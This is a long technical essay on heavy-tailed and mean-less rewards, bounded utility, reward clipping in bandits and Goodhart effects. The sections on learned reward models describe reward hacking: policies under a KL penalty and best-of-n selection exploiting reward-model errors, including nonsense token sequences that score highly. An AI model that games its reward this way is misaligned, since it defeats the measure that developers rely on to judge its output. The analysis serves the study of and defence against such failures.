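Christiano calls giving up unbounded utility by far the easiest solution, but doubts that we can choose to do so, because a utility function only describes what an agent cares about. For anyone who insists on unbounded utility, he suggests the drastic step of no longer using probability distributions to represent uncertainty.

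A milder proposal in the discussion below the essay keeps utility unbounded but requires extreme outcomes to be improbable enough for expectations to exist. In a bandit, every arm must then have a mean. The condition is sensible where it holds, but an agent can't always choose its beliefs to suit its utility. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a work in progress, considers an agent with a Solomonoff prior, which gives each computable hypothesis a probability that depends on the length of its shortest description. Since a large number can have a short description, the probability of a universe labelled by the number m falls only about as fast as 1/m. If the value of these universes grows with m, the expected utility diverges.

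Bounded utility avoids these contradictions, but Russell and Isaacs prove that it isn't strictly necessary. Their principle also allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, so that an agent compares gambles first on the most important kind of value and uses lesser kinds to break ties. Each kind must still be bounded, so for scores that measure a single kind of value, with no infinite differences, the principle requires an ordinary bound.

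### An arctangent utility

A convenient bounded utility for a score x is arctan(x/s), where the designer chooses a positive s. It is nearly linear when |x| is much smaller than s and levels off when |x| is much larger. Its expectation for a Cauchy gamble with centre m and scale k has a simple formula.

To derive it, let Z be an independent Cauchy variable with centre 0 and scale s. The probability that Z falls below x is 1/2 + arctan(x/s)/π, so an agent with this utility in effect maximises its chance of beating Z. The difference between the gamble and Z is Cauchy with centre m and scale k + s, because scales add. The chance that it is positive is 1/2 + arctan(m/(k + s))/π. The expected utility is therefore arctan(m/(k + s)), and the *certainty equivalent*, the sure score that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble, is

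m / (1 + k/s).

With m = k = 1, this is 0.5 at s = 1 and 0.99 at s = 100. An agent offered a sure 0.75 instead should take it if s is below 3 and gamble if s is above 3. The choice between two Cauchy gambles can also depend on s. The table adds a gamble with centre 3 and scale 10, which is better than the first when s is above 3.5.

| s | Certainty equivalent, centre 1 and scale 1 | Certainty equivalent, centre 3 and scale 10 |
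|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.97 |

As s grows, the certainty equivalent approaches the centre because the arctangent is symmetric. Suppose instead that the utility is still nearly a straight line around 0, but its upper limit is twice as far from 0 as its lower limit. As both limits move outwards in proportion, the certainty equivalent approaches m + 0.22k, the same value that cut-offs at −c and 2c gave in the debate about principal values. Bounding utility gives a definite answer to every question about Cauchy gambles, but the answer depends on the ratio of the limits, however remote they are.

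### What agents with different bounds can agree on

Sprenger and Heesen (2011) argue in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that bounded utility still allows general conclusions about these gambles, even if each agent's answer depends on its own bound. They argue this at least for games that have a weak expectation, which is the value to which the average payoff over repeated plays converges in probability.

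Sprenger and Heesen first reject Easwaran's argument for using the weak expectation without bounding utility. Easwaran argues that an agent that repeatedly pays slightly more than the weak expectation will almost certainly end up behind. "Almost certainly" means with probability 1 − ε for some small ε, so he ignores what happens in the remaining cases. Sprenger and Heesen reply that an agent could, on the same grounds, set the worst results of the averaged game to zero, choosing a threshold so that their total probability is below ε. The averaged game then has limited losses and unlimited gains, and its mean is plus infinity. If the agent ignores the best results instead, the mean is minus infinity. For a game without an ordinary mean, this happens however small ε is, so allowing the agent to ignore rare outcomes doesn't determine what it should pay to play.

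The same manoeuvre works for every large number of plays, so it doesn't help that the average stays close to the weak expectation with high probability for each of them. A defender could demand that the agent ignore both tails equally. Sprenger and Heesen answer that this assumes what the defender has to prove, that one way of neglecting outcomes is privileged. Their objection is sound against an argument from repeated play alone, but it doesn't apply to Goodsell and Wilkinson's defence of treating the tails equally, which appeals to symmetry.

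Their positive result concerns a finite group of agents, each with its own continuous, strictly increasing and bounded utility v. Let Sₙ be the total payoff from n independent plays of a game with weak expectation μ. The certainty equivalent of the average payoff is v⁻¹(E[v(Sₙ/n)]), and they prove that

v⁻¹(E[v(Sₙ/n)]) → μ

for every agent in the group as n grows. The proof splits the possible averages into two parts. With probability at least 1 − ε, the average is so close to μ that its utility differs from v(μ) by at most some small δ. Otherwise the average may be anywhere, but if C is the largest absolute utility, the difference is at most 2C. The expected difference is then at most

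(1 − ε)δ + 2εC,

which is as small as we like for large n. Without the bound, the second term could be infinite, because a rare average might be bad enough to outweigh its low probability.

Agents with different bounds can therefore price a single Pasadena game differently, but their prices for the average of many games converge on ln 2. For the Altadena game, the corresponding prices converge on 1 + ln 2, and every agent always prefers the Altadena game to the Pasadena game. Sprenger and Heesen consider the disagreement about a single play reasonable because it reflects different attitudes to very large gains and losses.

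The Cauchy gamble has no weak expectation, so the theorem does not apply to it, and the arctangent formula shows that the theorem's conclusion also fails for it. The average of n independent plays of a Cauchy gamble has the same distribution as a single play. So for every n, an agent with s = 1 values the average of n plays with centre 1 and scale 1 at 0.5, and an agent with s = 100 values it at 0.99.

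The theorem is also about averages, while an agent usually receives the total, Sₙ. Sprenger and Heesen mention that their agents need not agree on the price of Sₙ, because bounded utility is not linear. The total of n such Cauchy plays has centre n and scale n, so its certainty equivalent is n/(1 + n/s). With s = 100, a thousand plays together are worth about 91, or 0.09 each, and no number of plays is worth more than 100.

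### Clipping each reward and bounding a whole history

Many reinforcement learning implementations do something similar to bounding utility: they clip each reward to a fixed range, often −1 to 1, before the agent learns from it. When DeepMind trained its early game-playing networks, it counted every positive change in an Atari score as 1 and every negative change as −1. Rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 have a mean, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the return stays between −10 and 10, so the value function exists and the ordinary guarantees apply to the clipped reward. But maximising the sum of clipped rewards is not the same as maximising a bounded utility of everything the agent receives.

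In the earlier example, the jackpot arm pays 2,000 once in 1,000 plays on average, and the sure arm always pays 1. If each reward is clipped at 1, the jackpot arm is worth 0.001 per play and the sure arm 1. Applying arctan(x/s) to each reward also favours the sure arm unless s is above about 860. Over a million rounds, however, the jackpot arm brings in about twice as much. An agent that applies the arctangent once, to the total, prefers the jackpot arm even at s = 1, because that arm's total is almost certain to be higher. Clipping each reward therefore makes the agent give up about half the total reward to avoid a risk that nearly vanishes over a million rounds.

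With Cauchy rewards, squashing the total can instead make an agent more cautious than squashing each reward separately. Suppose one arm's rewards have centre 1 and scale 1, the other arm always gives 0.75, and s = 10. An agent that squashes each reward separately prefers the Cauchy arm in every round. An agent that applies the same function to the total from playing one arm throughout prefers the Cauchy arm for up to three rounds but the sure arm for four or more, because the scale of the total grows with the number of rounds while s stays the same.

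A bounded utility of the total reward also makes the agent's choice depend on what it has already received. If one round remains and the total so far is w, the agent should choose the Cauchy arm when w is below 1.75 and the sure 0.75 when w is above it. Its state must therefore include the running total, whereas an agent with clipped rewards can ignore past rewards. Designers probably clip rewards for this convenience, but that is no reason to prefer the resulting goal.

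Dorn and colleagues clip the updates, and the clipping limits move with the estimate, so an arm centred on 6 still gets an estimate near 6. If the rewards are instead clipped to the range from −1 to 1, Cauchy arms with scale 1 and centres 5 and 6 have means of about 0.87 and 0.89. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.02, which takes far more data to detect.

A looser bound distorts the score less, but it also slows learning. Suppose ordinary UCB receives arctan(x/s), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, for Cauchy arms with centres 1 and 0. By the usual calculation, it needs up to about 5,000 plays of the worse arm in a million rounds at s = 1 and up to about 130,000 at s = 10. At s = 100, the figure exceeds a million. A bonus based on the observed variance would reduce the number of plays, but that number would still grow roughly in proportion to s.

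### Objections to bounded utility

A bounded utility has to become nearly flat somewhere. With arctan(x/100), preventing a loss of 10,000 from becoming a loss of 20,000 is worth about as much as raising a reward from 0 to 0.5, so few people would want an agent with this utility to manage a disaster. The same agent prefers a sure 100 to a 49% chance of any prize, however large, if it otherwise gets 0.

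In Vann McGee's version of the objection, which Russell and Isaacs discuss, if the utility of future happiness is bounded, there is some date so remote that an agent should give up a thousand years of bliss starting then for a chocolate bar today. Russell and Isaacs find that preference weird. They see nothing wrong with a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any positive probability of living longer, however small, provided the number of extra years was large enough, but bounded utility rules out his preferences.

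Sprenger and Heesen reply that an agent with bounded utility always prefers more to less, though extra wealth matters less and less. Hardly anyone, they argue, could name something that 10^100 dollars would buy and 10^50 would not. They also find it repellent that an agent with unbounded utility would have to exchange a long and happy life for a one in 10^100 chance of something sufficiently better, and lose everything if the gamble failed. Russell, in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that such tiny chances of enormous goods can outweigh any ordinary good.

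Russell and Isaacs give little weight to intuitions like these, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000. This is a good reason to be wary of appeals to what feels reasonable, but it also weakens the case against a bound, since McGee's chocolate bar example relies on how we feel about enormous quantities too. Russell and Isaacs end undecided. They think the argument from the Countable Sure Thing Principle is strong, but they are troubled that it would force a limit on how much saving more people from harm can matter.

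The second complaint is that a bound needs a scale and a zero point, and a stream of rewards supplies neither. With s = 10, an agent prefers a Cauchy gamble with centre 1 and scale 1 to a sure 0.75, but adding 2 to every payoff reverses the preference. Below zero, the curve makes the agent favour risk. At s = 1, for example, it prefers a Cauchy gamble with centre −1 and scale 1 to a sure −0.75. Goodsell's symmetry principles rule out such reversals, on the ground that a ranking should depend only on the relative distances between outcomes. This seems right for a score that already measures value, in which case the arctangent distorts the score.

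If the score is not yet a measure of value, the principles can't be applied until someone has worked out the utilities. The scale s is less arbitrary than it looks, because it can be estimated by asking what finite gambles are worth. For example, an even chance of 0 or 100 has a certainty equivalent of about 9 at s = 10, 41 at s = 100 and 49.9 at s = 1,000. If the agent, or the person it works for, can say what that gamble is worth, the answer largely determines s. Answers about negative scores help to locate the zero.

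Preferences about extreme outcomes are harder to settle this way. No one has reliable preferences between a one in a billion chance of 10^12 and a one in a trillion chance of 10^15, yet evaluating a Cauchy gamble with a large scale depends on such comparisons. If the agent compares all such gambles only by their mean score, however large the scores, then the score is the agent's utility and has no bound. Imposing a bound would replace the agent's preferences with others that are easier to compute.

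## Whether the reward is what matters or only a measurement of it

An agent that clips its rewards or ranks arms by their medians treats extreme rewards as unimportant, which may be right or wrong depending on what the rewards represent. Suppose the jackpot arm pays 2,000 once in a thousand pulls on average and nothing otherwise, while another arm always pays 1. If the rewards are money, the jackpot arm pays twice as much on average. If they are sensor readings and every 2,000 is a misfire, the jackpot arm is worthless. The agent receives the same numbers in both cases, so it can't use the rewards alone to determine which case it is in.

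Zhong and colleagues' model, a fixed centre plus symmetric noise, fits the sensor, but one of their motivating examples is price movements in financial markets. A sudden jump in a share's price is noise to an analyst estimating its underlying trend, but a gain to a fund that owns it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) make a similar point in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about an agent that trades shares. Its profits are heavy-tailed and are also what its owner wants. If they were clipped, the agent would have no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the clipping limits.

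With Cauchy rewards, ignoring the extremes means ignoring most of the money gained and lost. In 10,000 plays of a standard Cauchy arm, only about 6% of the rewards are above 10 or below −10, but they typically make up about three quarters of the total size of all gains and losses.

### What the better arm is worth over many plays

Suppose again that arms A and B give independent Cauchy rewards with centres 1 and 0 and scale 1. An agent that always plays A has a 35% chance of ending with a lower total than an agent that always plays B, however long they play. After T plays, the difference between their totals is Cauchy with centre T and scale 2T, so the centre and scale grow at the same rate.

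After a million plays, A's median lead is one million, but half the time the difference lies outside the range from −1 million to 3 million. With a tail index of 1.5, the noise would grow only like T^(2/3), and A's advantage would eventually outgrow it. With a tail index of 0.5, the noise would grow like T², so the chance that A finishes behind would rise towards 50% the longer the agents play.

If the rewards are only measurements of a fixed quality, none of this matters. The agent that plays A obtains a total quality of T, and the other agent obtains 0. The 35% describes the sum of the measurements, which has no value in itself.

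If the rewards are what matters, one good reason to prefer A remains. A's total is more likely to exceed any given threshold, a property called stochastic dominance.

| Total after T plays | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Above −10T | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Above 0 | 75% | 50% |
| Above T | 50% | 25% |
| Above 10T | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Above 100T | 0.322% | 0.318% |

Anyone who prefers more to less can choose A on these grounds without calculating a mean. But A's advantage lies almost entirely in the middle of the distribution, so choosing it hardly changes the chance of a very large gain or loss.

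The 35% also depends on the arms being independent. Suppose A and B are two funds that hold the same shares, and A charges lower fees. Each market shock then affects both equally, and A finishes ahead by the difference in fees.

Dominance no longer settles the choice when the arms have different scales. If arm C has centre 1 and scale 10, an agent that treats the rewards only as measurements should prefer C to B, because C's centre is higher and its larger noise only makes the centre harder to estimate. If the rewards are money, C has a 23% chance of losing more than 10T over T plays, compared with 3% for B, so a cautious agent could reasonably choose B.

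### Errors in a learned reward

Developers who train language models on human preferences know that their reward is a measurement. A learned reward model gives each response a proxy reward U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error. Training then searches for responses with high proxy rewards, so the policy can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. This makes errors more dangerous than they are in a bandit, where the agent receives noisy rewards but can't choose the noise.

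The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it in nats, take the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original model, and average this over the new policy's responses. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to the original that the reward model can still judge its responses fairly well.

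Kwa and colleagues proved that this safeguard can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. For example, suppose that under the original model the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. Rewards above 1,000,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. Now suppose a new policy behaves like the original model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives responses from this extreme group. Even if all of them score only just above 1,000,000, the expected reward rises by about 1,000. The divergence is

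0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats.

The same increase requires even less divergence at higher rewards. Moving a probability of one in a million to rewards above a billion also adds about 1,000, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. The proof uses the general version of this step. Raising the probability of rewards above t to c/t adds at least about c to the expected reward, while the divergence tends to zero as t grows. Since c can be any number, the possible gain in expected reward has no limit, however strict the limit on divergence.

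With normally distributed rewards, a policy within 0.02 nats of the original can raise the mean by at most 0.2 standard deviations. If the true value V is also normal, with a standard deviation of 1, then in the example the proxy reward rises by 1,000 while V rises by at most 0.2. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

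The mean exists throughout this example. It is 2 under the original model, and the theorem assumes that it is finite. Kwa and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" for any distribution whose tail falls more slowly than every exponential, which includes more than power laws. A lognormal reward, whose logarithm is normal, is heavy-tailed in this sense even though all its moments are finite. If that logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same gain of 1,000 requires about 0.09 nats. Checking that the mean exists is therefore not enough to rule out the problem.

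Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must end this way. The policies in their proof are one family among many that score highly, and in practice reward and divergence may both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They see more danger when the developer holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once the expected reward is large, a policy loses little reward if its ordinary responses get worse, and it gains more if its rare errors become more extreme. A bounded reward function would prevent this.

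They proved a related result for an agent that accepts any response scoring above a threshold. The error must be independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, but it doesn't need a mean, so the result covers Cauchy errors. Suppose the true value V is standard normal and the error is standard Cauchy. Responses scoring above 10 have an average true value of about 0.1, and those scoring above 1,000 an average of about 0.001. Raising the threshold selects almost entirely for larger errors rather than better responses. If the error were standard normal, responses scoring above 10 would have an average true value of about 5.

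Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, V is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Mediocre responses get nearly all the highest scores, so the true value of the selected responses stays below about 1 no matter how high the threshold is.

### When the true value is heavy-tailed too

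True value can have a heavy tail, just as the error can. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to discrepancies that depend on the goal. It also describes a benign form, in which the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the measure tends to zero. It reports that when the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both heavy-tailed, the measure's usefulness depends on which tail is heavier.

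Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true value and an independent error, both with power-law tails. When the score is very large, almost always only one of the two is large. If the true value exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5 and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t^2, about 99% of scores above 10,000 are high because the response really is that good. If we swap the two tails, only about 1% are. Clipping the scores would remove mostly real value in the first case and mostly error in the second, even though the scores have the same distribution in both.

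### Bounds that allow for heavier tails

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proposes penalising a different quantity, the Rényi divergence. If a response has probability q under the original model and p under the new policy, the Rényi divergence of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ q (p/q)^α,

where α is above 1. The power α makes a large increase in the probability of a rare response expensive. In the example above, the new policy makes the extreme responses a billion times as likely. Its divergence of order 2 is ln(10⁶), or about 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 nats of KL divergence.

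The theorem assumes that rewards are *sub-Weibull*, meaning that for some K and θ,

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ).

Normal rewards satisfy this with θ = 2, and a θ below 1 allows considerably heavier tails. But every moment is finite for every θ, so the assumption excludes all power laws, including the Cauchy distribution and the example with tail 1/t². Under this assumption, the increase in expected reward is at most

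C × (2^(1/θ) × (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where D is the Rényi divergence, C measures the scale of the rewards and c depends on α and θ. A limit on D therefore rules out unlimited gains in proxy reward. The bound is loose, though. At θ = 0.5 and α = 2 it still allows a gain of at least 8.9 times C when D is zero, although a policy that has not changed gains nothing. It also limits only the proxy reward and doesn't guarantee that the true value improves.

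Hölder's inequality extends some of this protection to power laws. Bounding the divergence of order α bounds the expected reward if the original rewards have a finite absolute moment of order α/(α − 1). For a tail index a, α must exceed a/(a − 1), which is 3 when a is 1.5 and 11 when a is 1.1. The required order grows without limit as a approaches 1, and no order is high enough for Cauchy rewards. A different divergence can therefore protect a heavy-tailed reward that has a mean, but not one without a mean.

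The two penalties also lead to different policies. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential function of its reward. With a Rényi penalty of order 2, the best policy drops responses whose reward is below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their reward exceeds it. If the rewards follow a power law, the exponential weights have an infinite sum, so no best policy exists under the KL penalty.

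The same assumption bounds the reward gain from *best-of-n* sampling, in which the original model writes n responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. This gain grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). At θ = 0.5, going from 100 responses to 10,000 multiplies this quantity by 4. With Cauchy rewards, the same increase in n would multiply the typical highest score by 100.

To test the Rényi penalty, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The small reward model's scores were not heavy-tailed enough, so the researchers raised each standardised score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. At the power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and 0.5 becomes 0.004. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed while the training reward kept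 rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead of raising them to a power gave a similar pattern.

In a further experiment, the policy searched directly for sequences of tokens (units of text) that a reward model scores highly even when they are nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the highest rewards became more extreme, and the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two models' scores tended to rise together.

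These results support the proposal, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty's shape. All the runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same policy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty. A fairer comparison would tune each coefficient separately. Quality was also measured with a second reward model, which may share some of the first one's errors.

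### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses by a chat model, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in expected reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. By contrast, the policy in the theoretical example gains 1,000 with a divergence of 0.02 nats.

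Light-tailed scores can still mislead. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The problems were in mathematics and programming and had checkable answers. Correct answers scored higher on average in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average but the scores of wrong answers varied more, which gives wrong answers an advantage in the extreme upper tail.

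If both sets of scores are normal, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n = exp(g²/(2d²))

answers, where g is the difference between the means and d is the difference between the standard deviations. For one reward model on a set of school mathematics problems, correct answers had a mean of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, while wrong answers had a mean of −4.0 and a variance of 1.4. These figures give an n of about 22. Choosing the highest score from a few answers would then help, but choosing from thousands would usually select a wrong answer.

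The effect was large on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking. With one reward model, accuracy on these problems fell from 16% when choosing among 32 answers to 4% when choosing among 8,192. Accuracy across all problems still rose from 33% to 37%, so extreme rewards were misleading for some problems but informative for others.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) also found large differences between prompts. They estimated the tail of a reward model's scores separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and the tails ranged from light to heavy. But they first scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so "heavy" here means that many responses score close to the maximum. Scores limited to that range always have a mean, and these estimates are not evidence for or against power laws.

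It is easy to mistake one kind of tail for another. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied a classifier's toxicity scores for text from four language models, with 30,000 prompts per model. A standard estimate put the tail index between about 0.8 and 1.1, close to that of the Cauchy distribution. This estimate was an artefact of the scores piling up just below their maximum of 1. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no maximum, the tails looked light.

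Small samples caused another false alarm. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the difference almost vanished. These were toxicity scores, not training rewards, but anyone estimating the tail of a reward model's scores faces the same problems.

### Finding out which case applies

Even a perfect estimate of the tail would not show whether an extreme reward reflects real value or measurement error. To tell them apart, the designer needs information from outside the stream of rewards. The simplest source is a second, independent reading of the same outcome. If a sensor with standard Cauchy noise shows 50,000 for an outcome whose true quality is 1, a second reading has a 94% chance of falling between −9 and 11. If the second reading is also near 50,000, the outcome itself is probably extreme.

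A learned reward model usually gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again reveals nothing about the model's errors. The designer needs a different check, such as a person's judgment, a test that the response must pass, or a model trained on different data. Where correct answers are available, Yano and colleagues' approach works well. If the share of correct answers keeps rising as scores increase, the extreme scores carry real information, and if it falls, they are mostly error. This result applies only to the range of scores the designer has checked, since a heavier-tailed error could still dominate at higher scores.

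When the reward is money, a designer can tell whether a gain is real by checking whether the payment arrives. A trading agent's recorded profit of 50,000 counts if the trade settles, but not if the price was a misprint. The designer still has to ask whether a real gain matters in proportion to its size, which is a question about utility.

Many designers will have both real and false extremes in the same data. They can check extreme rewards before deciding whether to discard them. In 10,000 plays of a standard Cauchy arm, about 64 rewards exceed 100 in absolute value, and these typically make up about half the sum of all the absolute values. Checking those 64, losses as well as gains, would therefore cover about half of that sum, but it would miss any real jackpot that the sensor recorded as an ordinary reward.

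## Whether rewards without a mean occur in practice

Money, computer memory and time are all finite, so every real reward has a lower and an upper limit, and therefore a mean. A sceptic can conclude that undefined means occur only in formulas, never in the rewards an agent receives. Chen and Wang open their survey of infinite-mean models with this objection. They reply that such models often fit the data better, and that imposing a limit can give varying or even misleading results.

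Even when a reward distribution has a mean, an agent may be unable to learn it. Suppose rewards follow a standard Cauchy distribution, and a designer discards any above 1,000,000 or below −1,000,000. The remaining rewards have a mean of exactly 0. A cut-off at ±M gives them a variance of about 2M/π, which is 637,000 here, so their standard deviation is about 798. The average of n rewards then has a standard error of 798/√n, and the agent needs about 64 million rewards to bring this down to 0.1. The sample median has the same standard error after about 250 rewards.

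In a shorter run, the cut-off rarely makes any difference. Among 10,000 Cauchy rewards, the chance that any exceeds a million in size is 0.6%. The agent's average is therefore still more than 1 from the centre about half the time, as it would be without the cut-off.

The number of rewards needed is proportional to the cut-off. For a cut-off of 10^14, roughly the world's annual output in dollars, an agent would need 6.4 × 10^15 rewards, which would take about 200 years to receive at a million a second. Even simulated Cauchy rewards strictly have a mean, because the largest number in a computer's standard format is about 1.8 × 10^308, but plain UCB still did badly in the simulations by Dorn and colleagues.

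When gains and losses are not symmetric, the mean also depends on where the cap is. For a Pareto loss with tail index 0.7, raising the cap from one million to ten million doubles the mean from about 208 to 417, and each further tenfold increase roughly doubles it again. A designer can't infer the cap from ordinary losses, so one who knows it only to within a factor of ten knows the mean only to within about a factor of two.

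Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, prove that losses without a mean can keep some of their odd behaviour when capped. For example, if U is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of two independent losses of the form 1/U is more likely to exceed 10 than a single loss is. Capping each loss at a million gives it a mean of 14.8, but the average is still more likely to exceed 10. A company that would fail at a loss of 10 is therefore safer with one whole loss than with half of each of two.

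### Measured tails

Papers on heavy-tailed bandits often motivate the subject by listing applications. Tajdini and colleagues name four: returns on volatile assets, the value of conversions (purchases and other actions that follow an advertisement) in online advertising, packet delays in communication networks, and oscillations in the brain's cortex. They cite a source for each but give no tail indices.

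Asset returns have been studied most, and their means look finite. A 2001 survey by Rama Cont, quoted on the web page *Stylized Facts*, puts the tail index between two and five for most data sets. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) reports estimates between 3.1 and 3.3 for daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from 1985 to 2025. The widest of their 95% intervals runs from 2.4 to 4.3. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) estimates 2.69 from the 50 largest daily losses on the S&P 500 and 2.85 from the 500 largest. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, found heavy tails in every type of market they examined, including two cryptocurrencies, and the tails were heavier for losses than for gains.

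These studies measure logarithmic returns, but an investor's profit depends on the price, which is an exponential function of the logarithmic return. If logarithmic gains followed a power law without limit, tomorrow's expected price would be infinite. With a tail index of 3, though, the terms that make the expectation infinite start to grow only once the price has risen 55-fold in a day. Nobody has data that far into the tail, so the infinite expectation comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

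The list gives no reason to think that advertising rewards or neural signals lack a mean. A purchase costs at most the price of what is on sale, and a recording of brain activity cannot exceed the range of its amplifier. These limits don't show how quickly an average converges, but they are much closer to typical values than the world's money supply is to a typical trade.

In the simplest queueing model of network delays, jobs arrive at random and one server handles them in order. The mean wait is proportional to the mean square of the time each job takes. If these times have a tail index of 1.5, their mean is finite but their mean square is infinite, so the mean wait is infinite too. Real networks drop packets and abandon connections after a set time, which keeps the mean wait finite but makes it depend on the time limit.

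Large losses are the best candidates for rewards without a mean, but the bandit papers seldom mention them. Chen and Wang collect estimates from many studies, and the table lists some of them beside the share indices.

| Data | Estimated tail index | Mean, if the power law has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, daily logarithmic returns | 3.1 to 3.3 | Finite |
| S&P 500, daily logarithmic losses | 2.7 to 2.9 | Finite |
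| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | Finite or infinite |
| Banks' operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | Infinite in six lines |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | 0.85 | Infinite |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Infinite |
| Losses from nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | Infinite |
| Returns on some technological innovations | Below 1 | Infinite |

Most of these means are infinite rather than undefined, because a loss has only one heavy tail. A company that earned its income from innovations like those in the last row and was exposed to cyber losses would have an undefined mean profit if both power laws continued forever.

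### How hard it is to tell

Hill's method, a standard way to estimate a tail index, uses only the k largest values. It divides each by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. For independent data with an exact power-law tail of index a, the standard error is about a/√k. Distinguishing an index of 1.1 from an index of 1 therefore requires about 460 extreme values. If the power law describes only the top 5% of the data, this requires more than 9,000 observations.

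Estimates from smaller samples can err in either direction. In simulations in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records*, Hill's method with k = 5 gave an average estimate of about 1.26 for a Pareto distribution whose true index was 1, so an analyst would often have concluded that the mean was finite when it was infinite. *Financial Connectedness* (2026) shows the opposite risk, of concluding that the variance is infinite when it may be finite. With windows of 120 observations, the estimated index for individual stocks fell below 2, which would imply infinite variance, in 0.6% of cases. But in every one of those cases, a 95% upper bound found by resampling the data was at least 2, so none of them ruled out a finite variance.

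Even a large data set may not settle whether the mean exists. The banks recorded over 40,000 operational losses. Six of the eight business lines have tail-index estimates below 1, but only two of those estimates are significantly below 1 at the 95% level. Chen and Wang add that Hill's method can mislead when the tail is not close to an exact power law or when successive observations depend on one another. The same difficulties affect estimates for learned reward models, and the tails measured so far give no clear evidence that those rewards lack a mean.

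More data would narrow these estimates, but as Chen and colleagues put it, one can never be sure that an infinite-mean model generated a real data set. A tail that follows a power law up to the largest observed value could have any shape beyond it. It is more useful for a designer to ask whether an average will stabilize within the number of rewards the agent will receive. When that is in doubt, Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the order of the observations, such as the median, over those based on averages.

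### Ratios

Dividing by a quantity that has a mean can also produce a result with no mean. For example, if X is normal with mean 0, 1/X has no mean. The size of 1/X exceeds t whenever X is within 1/t of zero. For large t, the probability of this is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the tail index is 1. The same happens with any denominator whose probability density is continuous and positive at zero.

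The practical effect of the missing mean depends on the denominator's density near zero. If the denominator is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, its reciprocal has no mean, but the average of many draws is within 0.00005 of a fixed number about 94% of the time. If the denominator's mean is 1 instead, the average is only within about 8 of a fixed number that often. A reward defined as output per unit of measured cost could have this problem if the measurement is noisy enough to come out near zero.

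A trading agent's reward might be the average of its recent returns divided by their standard deviation, a common measure of performance relative to risk. Suppose the returns are independent and normal with mean 0. If the reward is calculated from two returns, it has a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, because the two returns are sometimes almost equal and their standard deviation is almost zero. If it is calculated from n returns, it has tail index n − 1. A designer can therefore give the reward a mean by using at least three returns, and a finite variance by using at least four.

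### Predictions with an unknown variance

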